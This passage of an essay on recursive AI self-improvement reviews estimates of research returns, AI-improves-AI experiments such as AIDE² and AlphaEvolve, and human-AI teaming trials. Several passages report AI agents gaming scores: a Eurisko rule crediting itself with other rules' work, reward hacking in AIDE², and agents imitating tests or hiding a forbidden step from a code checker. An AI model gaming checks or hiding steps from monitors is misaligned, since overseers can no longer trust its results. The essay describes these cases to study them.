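Other studies have estimated similar returns, but they add less support than fully independent studies would. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Thomas Houlden, uses a central value of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Davidson and Houlden state that both their paper and Eth and Davidson's draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu (one of Erdil's co-authors) and colleagues. An error in those estimates would affect both papers.

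Ho and Whitfill estimated a return of 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, all above the threshold. But in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), they argued that all such claims rest on weak data and on models that may have the wrong form, and that targeted experiments would help more than further work on the historical record.

### What human research cannot reveal

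Nearly all these estimates come from a period when people did the research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that AI contributed nothing to the research before 2025, which was reasonable for most of their data. The returns in chess, computer vision and the wider economy also come from human organizations hiring more people or running more tests.

A workforce of AI systems might duplicate effort more than people do, because a million copies of one model could all have the same idea and overlook the same alternative. It might also duplicate less, because the copies could read each other's results immediately and divide the work without meetings. Either would change λ, and records of human teams don't show which is more likely. Nor do they show how much research would benefit from cleverer researchers, so Yudkowsky's objection to relying on the history of science applies equally to the history of software.

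AI research has also never continued for long without additional chips. Staff, computing power and data all grew together, so researchers cannot tell from the record how much progress the staff would have made with the other two fixed. The simple division of growth rates is accurate only while progress is steady, so it would become unreliable if AI research began to run away, which is when people would most need a correct answer.

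## Experiments in which AI improves AI

Some researchers have built small feedback loops in which AI improves AI, to test how well AI systems would do research, because records of human research cannot show this. The earliest loop was built before Vinge wrote his essay.

### From proof to trial and error

In the late 1970s the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began writing Eurisko, a program that used rules of thumb to look for new ideas. It stored the rules in the same form as the ideas, so it could apply the rules to each other to produce new rules. Lenat used it to design a fleet for a national space-battle game tournament in 1981, and won. He won again the next year, although the organizers had changed the game's rules.

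Getting Eurisko to improve its own rules was harder. One new rule rose almost to the top of the program's ranking by finding valuable rules and listing itself as one of their discoverers. Lenat eventually decided that such programs needed common sense, and from 1984 he worked on Cyc, a huge hand-built collection of everyday knowledge.

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a much stricter design, the Gödel machine. It may rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will bring better results than leaving the code alone. That requirement would rule out a rule that merely got credited for other rules' work, but it would also rule out almost every useful change. For example, nobody knows how to prove that a new kind of memory will help an AI system write better software, because that depends on how a huge trained model behaves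 on messy tasks.

Later designers gave up on proof and kept whatever scored better in tests. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) starts with an AI agent that writes software, lets it edit its own scaffold, and tries each new version on programming tasks. It keeps many working versions, since a mediocre one may lead to a better one. In its main experiment, the share of real software bugs that the agent could fix rose from 20 to 50 percent, although the AI model inside it never changed.

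Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, works on other programs instead of its own scaffold. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores them, and further proposals build on the best versions. One of the programs performed a calculation used in training Gemini itself. AlphaEvolve made it 23 percent faster, creating a real but very weak feedback loop that shortened Gemini's training by about 1 percent.

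Testing is far more practical than proof, but it brings back Eurisko's problem, because a change can raise a score without improving anything else.

### Hidden grades and fixed budgets

Weco AI, which builds AI research agents, was more careful than most about this problem when it designed AIDE², which it presented in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes two loops, one inside the other.

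In the inner loop, a research agent receives working code and a score to raise. It writes a new version, runs it, checks the score and tries again until it has spent a fixed dollar budget, which covers both the AI model's fees and the cost of running the code. It then submits one version. The three kinds of task are training machine-learning models, inventing algorithms for programming-contest puzzles, and improving the scaffolds of other AI agents.

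In the outer loop, a second agent improves the research agent. Each step goes like this:

1. The outer agent reads the code and grades of earlier research agents, and rewrites the best one so far.
2. The rewritten agent attempts all the tasks, with the same budgets as its predecessors.
3. A grading program scores its solutions on data that the agent could not see while it worked, and averages the results into a single grade.
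4. If the grade is the highest so far, the rewritten agent becomes the one that the next step rewrites.

The hidden data make it harder to win by gaming the visible score. The fixed budgets prevent an agent from winning by spending more, so a higher grade means more progress per dollar.

Srikanth and colleagues began with a stripped-down version of an older agent and ran the outer loop for eight days. The loop proposed 99 rewrites and accepted seven. The agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own commercial agent, the product of two years of human engineering, scored 0.749 on the same tasks.

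Weco's commercial agent, the product of two years of human engineering, was the outer agent that wrote all 99 rewrites in the eight-day run. The starting agent also shared much of the commercial agent's design. The result therefore does not show that eight days of machine work beat two years of human work.

The improvements show no sign of accelerating. In the published eight-day run, the loop accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so after the first two, each took 8 to 22 steps. Two other complete runs accepted only two and four rewrites, so the published run was the most productive of the three.

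### What the rewrites changed

The starting agent always built on its highest-scoring solution. The final agent divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits and aggressive rewrites. It favors the ones that have worked best so far but keeps trying the others, using a standard method from 2002. Every five steps, it also continues work on its best solution with a different strategy.

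The other large change was to the agent's memory. The starting agent put its whole history into each request to the AI model, so the requests kept getting longer and more expensive. The final agent sent a short summary instead, plus recent error messages if more than about one attempt in seven had failed. Its requests were typically 7 to 50 times shorter, depending on the benchmark, so the same money could pay for more attempts.

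These are sensible improvements that a good engineer might make. Some other changes did less. One new rule, meant to avoid choosing solutions that had scored well by luck, never altered the agent's choice. Srikanth and colleagues cannot say which parts of the final agent produce its gains.

The final agent contains a patch for a fault in the grading of one task, where a single failed test case crashed the scoring of all the others. The repair was legitimate, but it may have raised the grade without making the agent a better researcher. It also means that the agent's code could affect the hidden scoring, so in other circumstances such a loop might learn to weaken its own test.

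Picking the highest of a hundred noisy grades favors lucky agents, so the results on other benchmarks are better evidence. Srikanth and colleagues tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the selection. Three covered machine learning and programming contests, and the fourth involved improving a physics-based weather forecasting program, unlike anything in the original tasks. The final agent matched or beat Weco's commercial agent on all four. But on two of them, the agent from step 47 did better than the final one, so the later gains did not carry over reliably.

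The researchers also measured reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what it is supposed to measure. The agents wrote code to speed up an isolated calculation, and the researchers checked how much of the speedup remained when the code ran in a real training program. The starting agent hacked the score in 55 percent of cases, the final agent in 32 percent and the commercial agent in 39 percent. With only 38 cases, the gap between the last two is about three cases and could easily be chance. The drop from 55 to 32 percent is more convincing, and it is encouraging because the loop never selected directly for less hacking.

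### A better researcher, but perhaps no better an improver

In recursive self-improvement, the improved system has to carry out the next round of improvement. In the eight-day run, the commercial agent did all the rewriting instead. The run therefore shows that AI can improve an AI research agent, but not that the improved agent is any better at making such improvements, which a runaway would require.

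Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately in what they call the ignition test. They took the agent from step 47 and either let it rewrite itself or had the commercial agent continue rewriting it. They ran each version three times, for 50 steps each time. The final grades averaged 0.780 when the agent rewrote itself and 0.782 when the commercial agent rewrote it.

The self-improved agent did get close to its final grade after about 20 steps, compared with 40 for the commercial agent. If that difference were real, it would be important, because it would mean the loop had become faster. But the runs varied so much that Srikanth and colleagues called the result inconclusive, and they said that doing enough further runs to settle it would be prohibitively expensive.

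The original run finished at 0.778, so three different continuations from the same agent all stopped within 0.004 of one another. The two outer agents may be equally good, or Gemini 3 Flash, the AI model that powered the research agent, may have been unable to score much above 0.78 on these tasks whatever code surrounded it. If the model was the limit, the scores had too little room to differ for the test to show which improver was better.

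A more informative experiment would have each improved agent run the next round of improvement for several generations, on tasks with plenty of room for improvement, and record the resources needed for each gain. Improvement would seem to be accelerating if those resources fell from one generation to the next, and slowing if they rose. One comparison between two generations, with three runs each, cannot distinguish these cases.

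### When such loops level off

Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, offer a general argument about when self-revision must slow down. Suppose that a system's quality has a maximum, *B*, that it starts at *V*, and that each round adds a gain *g*. Then:

*g*₁ + *g*₂ + *g*₃ + … ≤ *B* − *V*

The total gain can't exceed the difference between the starting grade and the highest possible grade, so if the rounds continue forever, the gains have to shrink towards zero. If the highest possible grade in AIDE² is 1, for example, a run that starts at 0.703 can gain at most 0.297. It could gain a steady 0.01 per round for at most 29 rounds.

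A system can keep making gains of at least some fixed size only if its ceiling keeps rising. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that this depends on whether the range of changes the system can reach is fixed or growing. Rewriting the scaffold can make that range grow. For example, an agent might write a script that tests one part of a program in isolation, then use it to check repairs it previously could not check. The agent can then fix more bugs with the same underlying model.

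Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues assume that this cannot continue forever, because a frozen model has a ceiling that no scaffold can raise. They conclude that an AI system whose model never changes can still improve unpredictably for a while before it levels off. Safety rules that call for a new assessment only after the model is retrained would miss that improvement. The researchers cite an experiment by Xue and Yang in which a model designed its own improvement process as it went along. This process beat more rigid methods when the model was strong but did worse than them when the model was of medium ability, which fits the idea that the model limits what a scaffold can do.

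The mathematics is sound, but the conclusion follows mostly from assuming a ceiling. Any score with a maximum must level off, even if the underlying ability keeps growing. An agent that halves its error rate every round would score 50 percent, then 75, then 87.5, so its gains would halve each time even though each improvement was as impressive as the last. The choice of scale matters here as much as it did in Chalmers's argument. The result also doesn't show how high a frozen model's ceiling is, and a loop could become dangerous long before reaching it.

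Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues proposed an experiment to test the idea but did not run it. Researchers would keep one model fixed, add new abilities to its scaffold one at a time, and measure whether the agent could then solve problems it had failed to solve before, however often it tried.

They did collect evidence that current agents level off. They gave agents four rounds to fix each of 55 real software bugs, and nearly all the improvement came at the start. In 401 real programming sessions with AI, the amount of code changed between saved versions also fell steadily. But it fell the same way in 9,395 sessions from before AI tools existed, so the decline may have more to do with how programming projects go than with AI.

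Their bug-fixing agents also tended to fail on the same bugs. Across 30 runs, 23 of the 55 bugs each defeated at least half of the runs, and every run failed on at least one of those 23. This supports the worry that many copies of one model would duplicate each other's work, which would lower λ in the growth equation. However, all the agents used models from one company and very similar instructions, so a more varied group might do better.

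### Improving the model itself

If a fixed model ultimately limits how far a loop can improve, a lasting loop has to include training. *PARETORSI-GYM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests one part of training, the choice of data. An AI agent searches a public website for datasets, decides what to keep, and trains a small language model on the result. It then sees the model's scores in mathematics, programming, science, medicine and finance, and revises its choices for the next round. The agent has five rounds, each with a limit on the amount of data. As in AIDE², the final scores come from tests that the agent never saw.

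Wang and colleagues tried three agents on three small models from different developers. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Code running Claude Opus 5, raised the average score by 2.3 percentage points. OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol raised it by 0.6 points, and an open-source agent running a DeepSeek model lowered it by 0.3. These figures use the round in which each small model did best on the tests the agent could see.

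In seven of the nine combinations of agent and model, the best round came before the last. The models Claude Code trained had gained about 1 point by the end of the fifth round, less than half their best gain. This decline is the opposite of a runaway, though an agent could avoid some of the loss by stopping earlier.

The averages also hide losses in mathematics. On two of the three models, Claude Code's choices lowered mathematics scores by more than 4 points while raising medicine and programming scores by 4 to 15 points. The largest gain, in medicine, was on a model that initially often failed to end its answers properly, so some of the gain may reflect better-formed answers rather than more medical knowledge.

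The scaffold made a large difference here too. When Wang and colleagues changed the scaffold but kept the same AI model, the average gain varied from 0.2 to 4.3 points. A loop like AIDE² that found a better scaffold could therefore also make an agent better at training models. Nobody has yet combined such a loop with an agent that trains models. In ParetoRSI-Gym, the small model never takes over from the much larger one that is training it, so the experiment tests whether AI can do a piece of AI research but not whether the trained model can do the next piece.

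### Research with a clear score

Nearly all these experiments depend on a reliable score that people designed in advance. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers and found that self-improvement worked best where a computer could check the results strictly, as in mathematics and programming, and worst where a model had to judge itself. Almost none of the papers studied systems that could also change their own measure of improvement.

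AI can already do impressive research when there is a good way to score the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running Claude Opus 4.8 to fix ten faults in small language models, including deception, flattery and a tendency to invent facts. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested them and shared the results. Each test took about half an hour of training on one chip.

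The best methods reduced all ten faults, and the improvement carried over to tests the agents had not seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers each spent up to eight hours devising a method for one of seven faults. The agents beat the best human method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting the agents with a human idea did not help.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest was uneven. The researchers had to submit an idea without testing it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 methods they had tried and scored. But the ability to try many methods cheaply is also a real advantage of AI researchers. Per hour, an agent cost about $4 to run and the researchers cost $150. Trying 150 methods at half an hour each takes only 75 hours on one chip, though the same number of tests on a leading model would need far more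 chip time.

One of their trials more closely resembled the work of an AI company. Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the researcher and trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a leading model at the time. On the ten faults alone, the trained model's behavior approached that of the version Anthropic released. This is direct evidence that an AI model can do useful work on a more capable one, but the training was meant to improve the model's conduct, not its ability to do research.

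Chen and colleagues also found that the agents cheated in 2.4 percent of 1,601 attempts, and excluded those cases. Some agents resubmitted the same method because chance might raise its score. Others made training data that imitated the test, or hid a forbidden step from the program that checked their code. The true rate may be higher, because the figure includes only the cheating that monitoring caught. In a loop that ran without supervision, a successful cheat could become part of the next system.

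### Research that calls for judgment

METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, is the best-known measure of how much work AI can do alone. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They note in the full title that these abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR had added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review. Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that called for judgment than at programming.

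One of the new tasks was to design a test of AI ability that METR's researchers could use. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed tests useful. AIDE² and ParetoRSI-Gym both needed people to build the tests that defined what counted as an improvement. Until AI systems can build such tests, people will have to direct the loop, even if AI can do everything else in it. In another task, models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

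METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the earlier tasks were self-contained and clearly specified, and that time-horizon measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend after allowing for errors in the human completion times. The horizon's doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

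Multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same difficulty, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Tadepalli's growth model uses the horizon to estimate how fast human work disappears. The finding affects that model less than it might seem to, because leading AI models are now well past 30 minutes, where difficulty rises more regularly with time.

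A larger uncertainty is how far these results apply to ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that horizons projected from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reported for its internal research tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two with the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Estimates that measure the loop's strength in index points may therefore overstate how much each point adds to a model's usefulness.

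### Choosing what to work on

Researchers have tested one kind of judgment, choosing what to study, more directly. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by a Claude model, discuss their disagreements and revise their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researchers were strongly confident that one was better. They estimated that another experienced researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77 percent of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

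With 92 pairs, a score of 60 percent has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so it is barely distinguishable from guessing. The test measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would work out, so an AI system with better judgment would lose marks whenever it disagreed with them. But the researchers were choosing between complete proposals in their own field, so their confident choices were very likely at least somewhat better than chance.

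*IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 proposals written by six language models, across four fields, with papers that appeared in 2026. The models were given the scientific literature as it stood in 2025. They often chose the same general problems and methods as the researchers, but rarely arrived at the same specific approach.

Most of the AI proposals with ideas that no human paper shared were probably weaker ideas rather than brilliant ones that people had overlooked. Experts rated AI proposals and the 2026 papers without knowing which were which, and they gave these proposals the worst ratings. Overall, the AI proposals came closest to the papers in presentation and were furthest behind in their expected chance of success.

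The agents in the study by Chen and colleagues did well without human ideas. Their success is compatible with these results because they could test an idea in half an hour and discard it if it failed, and good judgment matters much less when mistakes take so little time. A company testing ideas on its largest models could waste weeks of scarce computing time on a poor choice, and the same agents might do far worse there.

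### A whole laboratory is a longer loop

*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides the loop inside an AI company into three stages. Better models provide more research labor, more labor increases the company's total research effort, and more effort produces better models. The experiments so far mostly concern the first stage. AIDE² produced an agent that did more research per dollar, and Chen and colleagues showed that many cheap AI researchers can beat one round of human ideas.

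The second stage depends on computing power. In AIDE², each agent got the computing power it needed within its budget, and the tasks were small enough to allow many attempts. The run therefore could not show how much a shortage of chips would slow research. Davidson thinks such shortages may become serious later, even if they have not yet prevented AI from speeding up research.

The third stage may also work differently at full scale. Davidson points out that much algorithmic progress may come from methods whose benefits appear only in larger training runs, as the Transformer's did in Gundlach's experiments. Loops that test ideas only on small models cannot show how well AI would find such methods.

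Small experiments are also misleading about speed. AIDE² could propose and grade a new agent in two hours because it changed only the scaffold. Such short cycles would not be enough for a takeoff lasting days if Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are right that the gains from scaffolds end at a ceiling that only a better model can raise. Training a leading model takes months. A company's loop could therefore alternate between short bursts of progress after each new model and long waits for the next, unless AI also made training much faster.

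People also make many decisions before these experiments begin. Srikanth and colleagues, for example, chose the tasks, the budgets and the way to combine the scores before the first rewrite. A laboratory has no single hidden score for judging whether its next model is better, and it has to decide which abilities matter, how much risk is acceptable and when a promising project has failed. People still make those decisions, often with AI doing part of the work. A benchmark for AI working alone does not measure how much faster people and AI work together.

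## Controlled trials of people working with AI

The ordinary form of Vinge's intelligence amplification is a person using a computer. Researchers can test it by giving the same work to people with and without the computer and comparing the results. In a complete trial, they also give the work to the computer alone.

Comparing people who work with AI to people who work alone shows whether the tool helps, but for Vinge's argument it matters more whether a person and an AI together do better than the AI alone. Suppose a programmer works four times as fast with an AI model, but the model does equally well by itself. The programmer adds nothing, so a company in a hurry would leave the programmer out, and any runaway would take the AI route. For a runaway to take the other route, people would have to keep adding something as the machines improve, and each improved machine may not need the help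 that the last one did.

### Engelbart's laboratory

Douglas Engelbart, whose team Hanson used as an example of a toolmaking company's difficulties, built a laboratory around this route about thirty years before Vinge's essay. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he wanted to help people understand complex problems faster and solve some that had seemed insoluble. He didn't think people had to understand how the mind works first, because better tools would help with that research too.

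He called his method bootstrapping. His staff built a tool, used it in their own work, and refined it so that they could build the next tool faster. According to the Computer History Museum, he applied the idea to how organizations work as well as to computers, and he had up to 50 people working for him.

The main product was the On-Line System, or NLS. *Chronicle of the Death of a Laboratory* (Bardini and Friedewald, 2002) describes it as a place to do all of one's work, including writing, editing, scheduling and running programs. Users worked with a mouse in one hand and a five-key pad in the other, and seldom had to return to the keyboard. Its Journal permanently stored the staff's messages and documents, with links between them, and collected more than 30,000 entries in five years. Most of Engelbart's inventions were in full use inside the laboratory by the mid to late 1960s, according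 to the Doug Engelbart Institute's *The Engelbart Archive*.

The staff therefore had a working feedback loop, but faster editing sped up only part of their work. They still had to decide what to build, and people outside the laboratory had to want it.

Engelbart tried to bring more users into the loop. In 1967 he volunteered the laboratory to run the information center of the ARPANET, the military research network that preceded the Internet. He hoped that researchers across the country would start using NLS over the network. When he asked them what services they expected, their answers were vague and often contradictory, and most thought of the center as a library. The Journal and the NLS mail system never caught on outside the laboratory, and simpler email programs took over.

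Several of the people who built NLS, including Bill English and Jeff Rulifson, left in 1970 and 1971 for Xerox's new research center in Palo Alto, which went on to lead the development of personal computing. Engelbart believed that people had to develop along with their machines, so in 1972 he divided his staff into four groups that had to meet for at least two hours every week. The talk soon turned to raising children and philosophies of life. Bardini and Friedewald write that the experiment caused a crisis, which may partly explain why the laboratory contributed less to the network that year.

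No matching team built the same system with ordinary tools, so nobody can say how much bootstrapping sped up the work. *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart and English, 1968) describes a shared computer that had a 96-megabyte disk and could record a design but not propose one. Better machines might have strengthened the bootstrapping loop but would not have solved the laboratory's problems with users and staff, which a company trying the same plan today could also face.

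### Mixed teams in chess

Chess is a cleaner test because people, machines and mixed teams can all play each other. Vinge had wanted tournaments to admit mixed teams, and the first well-known match between such teams took place in León, Spain, in June 1998. Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov, and each could consult a computer. The match ended 3–3, though a month earlier Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 in fast games without computers. Kasparov concluded that the machines had canceled out his advantage in calculating tactics.

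In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament, open to any combination of people and machines. Several grandmasters entered with computers, but two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won using three computers at once. They were skilled at getting their programs to look deeply into the positions that mattered. Kasparov wrote in 2010 that weak players who used their computers well had beaten both strong computers alone and strong players who used their computers less well. This closely resembles Vinge's proposal to have human intuition guide a machine's search.

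The technology writer Kevin Kelly reported that mixed teams won 53 games in a 2014 freestyle tournament, while programs playing alone won 42. These totals are not adjusted for the number of entrants of each kind, so they are only rough evidence that people were still helping.

Chess programs have since become far stronger, and one running on a phone can beat the world champion. The best remaining evidence comes from correspondence chess, in which players have days to think about each move and may consult programs. Nearly every game at the highest level now ends in a draw. Players have access to much the same software, so if human judgment still added much, the best players should regularly beat the others. Good enough play may always lead to a draw, in which case a person has nothing left to add.

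A human partner probably adds little or nothing to the best programs' choice of moves. IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, so people remained useful to chess machines for perhaps fifteen or twenty years after the machines had surpassed them. That period ended when the programs stopped making mistakes that people could correct, even though human skill had not declined.

### A hundred experiments before modern AI

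*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest review of experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It covers 106 experiments with 370 separate results, drawn from a search of 5,126 papers. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so nearly all the AI systems in them are now obsolete.

Each result is an effect size, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. Pairs of a person and an AI scored 0.64 higher than people working alone. If scores follow a bell curve, the average pair would do better than about 74 percent of unaided people. But the pairs scored 0.23 lower than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

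| What the pair was compared with | Effect size |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of person and AI, all experiments | −0.23 |
| The better of the two, when the person was better alone | +0.46 |
| The better of the two, when the AI was better alone | −0.54 |
| The better of the two, in choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The better of the two, in creating something | +0.19 |

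The result for creative tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes, so it is too uncertain to rule out zero effect. The experiments show much more clearly that people and AI together did better than the AI alone when the person was the better of the two, and worse when the AI was.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. In more than 95 percent of the systems they reviewed, the AI made a suggestion and the person made the final decision. They cite one experiment that used the same design for several tasks. The AI was right 73 percent of the time both in spotting fake hotel reviews and in identifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI. On the birds, they were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI.

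This gets harder as machines improve, because they leave fewer mistakes to correct. When a person has the final say, the pair beats the machine only if the person corrects more of its wrong answers than they spoil of its right ones. Out of 100 birds, the AI got 27 wrong, and the person's choices gained 17 correct answers on balance. If the AI had been right 99 times out of 100, the person could have gained at most one correct answer, and would have lost nearly two by overruling 2 percent of the AI's correct ones.

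Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference. Giving the machine only the parts of a task it does best might work better, but only three of the experiments tried a fixed division of work. The review also covered only tasks that the person and the machine could each do alone, so it left out work that requires both, which would be the strongest case for Vinge's route.

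### Errors that cancel out

A person can improve the results of a more accurate machine, even without being able to tell when the machine is wrong, if the two make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 realistic written cases. Groups that combined people and AI models were more accurate than medical professionals or AI systems alone. Adding a model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of models. Groups with several of each were the most accurate.

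A majority vote works on the same principle. Suppose two doctors and one AI model each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 80 percent of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the majority is also right 80 percent of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time.

If the model improves to 95 percent accuracy and the doctors stay at 80, the majority is right 94.4 percent of the time, slightly less than the model alone. Giving the model's vote more weight cannot beat the model alone either, because even when both doctors disagree with it, the model is more likely to be right. The result could change with more doctors or a smaller gap in accuracy, and two doctors who agree on one diagnosis out of hundreds provide much stronger evidence than two who agree on a yes-or-no answer. But in general, people whose abilities stay the same contribute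 less to the vote as the model improves.

The study of diagnoses is good evidence that people could still improve on AI models in an important field. It is weaker evidence about research, where there is often no list of answers to vote on and no quick way to find out who was right.

In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) had teams check whether published results in quantitative social science could be reproduced, a task closer to research. Teams that used AI as an assistant did better than teams led by AI, but no better than teams without it. This reverses the usual pattern in the 2020–2023 experiments, where AI helped people but people often made the AI's results worse. An AI-led team is not quite the same as a machine working alone, so the result only suggests that people added something the AI lacked.

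### Programmers who thought they were faster

Programming matters more directly to the loop, because AI research is largely writing and testing code. Early trials found large gains from AI tools, but many used small artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server. Others measured output by lines of code or changes submitted, which can rise even when people get no more work done.

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, avoided both problems. Working at METR, they recruited 16 experienced programmers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects, and paid them $150 an hour. The trial went like this:

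1. Each programmer listed real tasks that the project needed, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature.
2. The programmer predicted how long each task would take with and without AI.
3. The researchers randomly chose whether the programmer could use AI on that task.
4. The programmer did the work, made any changes that the project's reviewers asked for, and reported the time it had taken.

The 246 tasks took two hours each on average. Most of the programmers who used AI worked in Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and ran Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. They could ignore the AI when they thought it would not help.

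Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent longer. The programmers had expected AI to cut the time by 24 percent, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut the time by 20 percent. Outside experts had also predicted a cut, with economists expecting 39 percent and machine-learning experts 38 percent.

The participants were unusually hard for AI to help. They had worked on their projects for an average of five years, and the projects had strict standards and averaged over a million lines of code. Someone who knows a program that well can often fix a problem faster than they can explain it to an AI. Only 44 percent had used Cursor before, though nearly all had used other AI tools. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the result, found evidence for five, and warned that many of the causes were specific to this setting.

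The slowdown is now mainly of historical interest because the AI models tested are nearly two years old. The gap between the programmers' beliefs about their speed and their measured speed is a more lasting finding, and a reason for caution about uplift figures based on self-reports.

### Why the trial could not be repeated

In August 2025, METR started a larger trial with newer tools. It covered 57 programmers, ten of them from the original study, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported that the returning programmers finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. The new recruits were 4 percent faster, with an interval from 15 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Both intervals include no effect, and METR considered both results unreliable.

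Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, which was a problem for METR's trial. Some refused to take part. Of those who took part, 30 to 50 percent said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take twenty. Another finished none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

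A trial can understate how much time AI saves if programmers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a programmer has one task that takes ten hours by hand and eight with AI, and another that takes 20 by hand and two with AI. Together, the tasks take 30 hours by hand and ten with AI, a saving of 67 percent. If the programmer submits only the first task, the trial records a saving of 20 percent.

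Measuring time had also become harder. A programmer could start an AI agent on one task and work on another while waiting, but then had to decide how many hours each had taken. Some programmers chose different tasks when they had AI, or wrote more tests and documentation, so the work they finished with AI differed from the work they finished without it.

METR concluded that AI was probably speeding programmers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) said more strongly that the new data suggested a "material acceleration". That is plausible given the people and tasks missing from the trial, but the claim depends as much on those gaps as on the recorded data.

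Researchers may have permanently lost the comparison with unaided people. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, calls the original trial the best evidence available and says its measurements are unlikely to be repeated. Another, *cyborg evals*, argues that programmers who are used to AI have become slower without it. In its hypothetical example, a task that took people eight hours without AI in 2024 takes them twenty now. If the essay is right, measured uplift could rise even if people working with AI got no faster. Someone who needed four hours with AI both times would appear to have gone from a twofold speedup to a fivefold one, only because they had become slower alone.

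### Comparing two models

One way around the refusals is to let everyone use AI and vary which model they get. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) reported a pilot of this design. Every participant had eight hours of active working time for the same task, making a script for fine-tuning (giving a trained model further training) run as fast as possible. METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5.

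People using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. Because the task was fixed, participants could not leave out the jobs that AI would help with most. The task was also real AI research, though a convenient kind to test because it can be scored by timing.

The gain from one model to the next is better evidence about a runaway than the gain from having AI at all, because it shows how much each improvement helps with later ones. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the loop would sustain itself if each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index made research about 15 percent more productive. A 1.8-fold gain would meet that threshold if the two models were at most about four points apart. But this assumes that a gain on one well-defined programming task would apply to all of AI research, including choosing what to study and waiting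 for chips.

The 1.8-fold figure compares one human-AI pairing with another. It does not show how either group would have done without AI, or whether Fable 5 needed a person at all. This is especially important because the trial counted active human time. If a future model could do the entire job after a single instruction, human time would fall almost to zero and the measured speedup would become enormous. The result would look like intelligence amplification even though the model had done nearly all the work.

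### From partner to bystander

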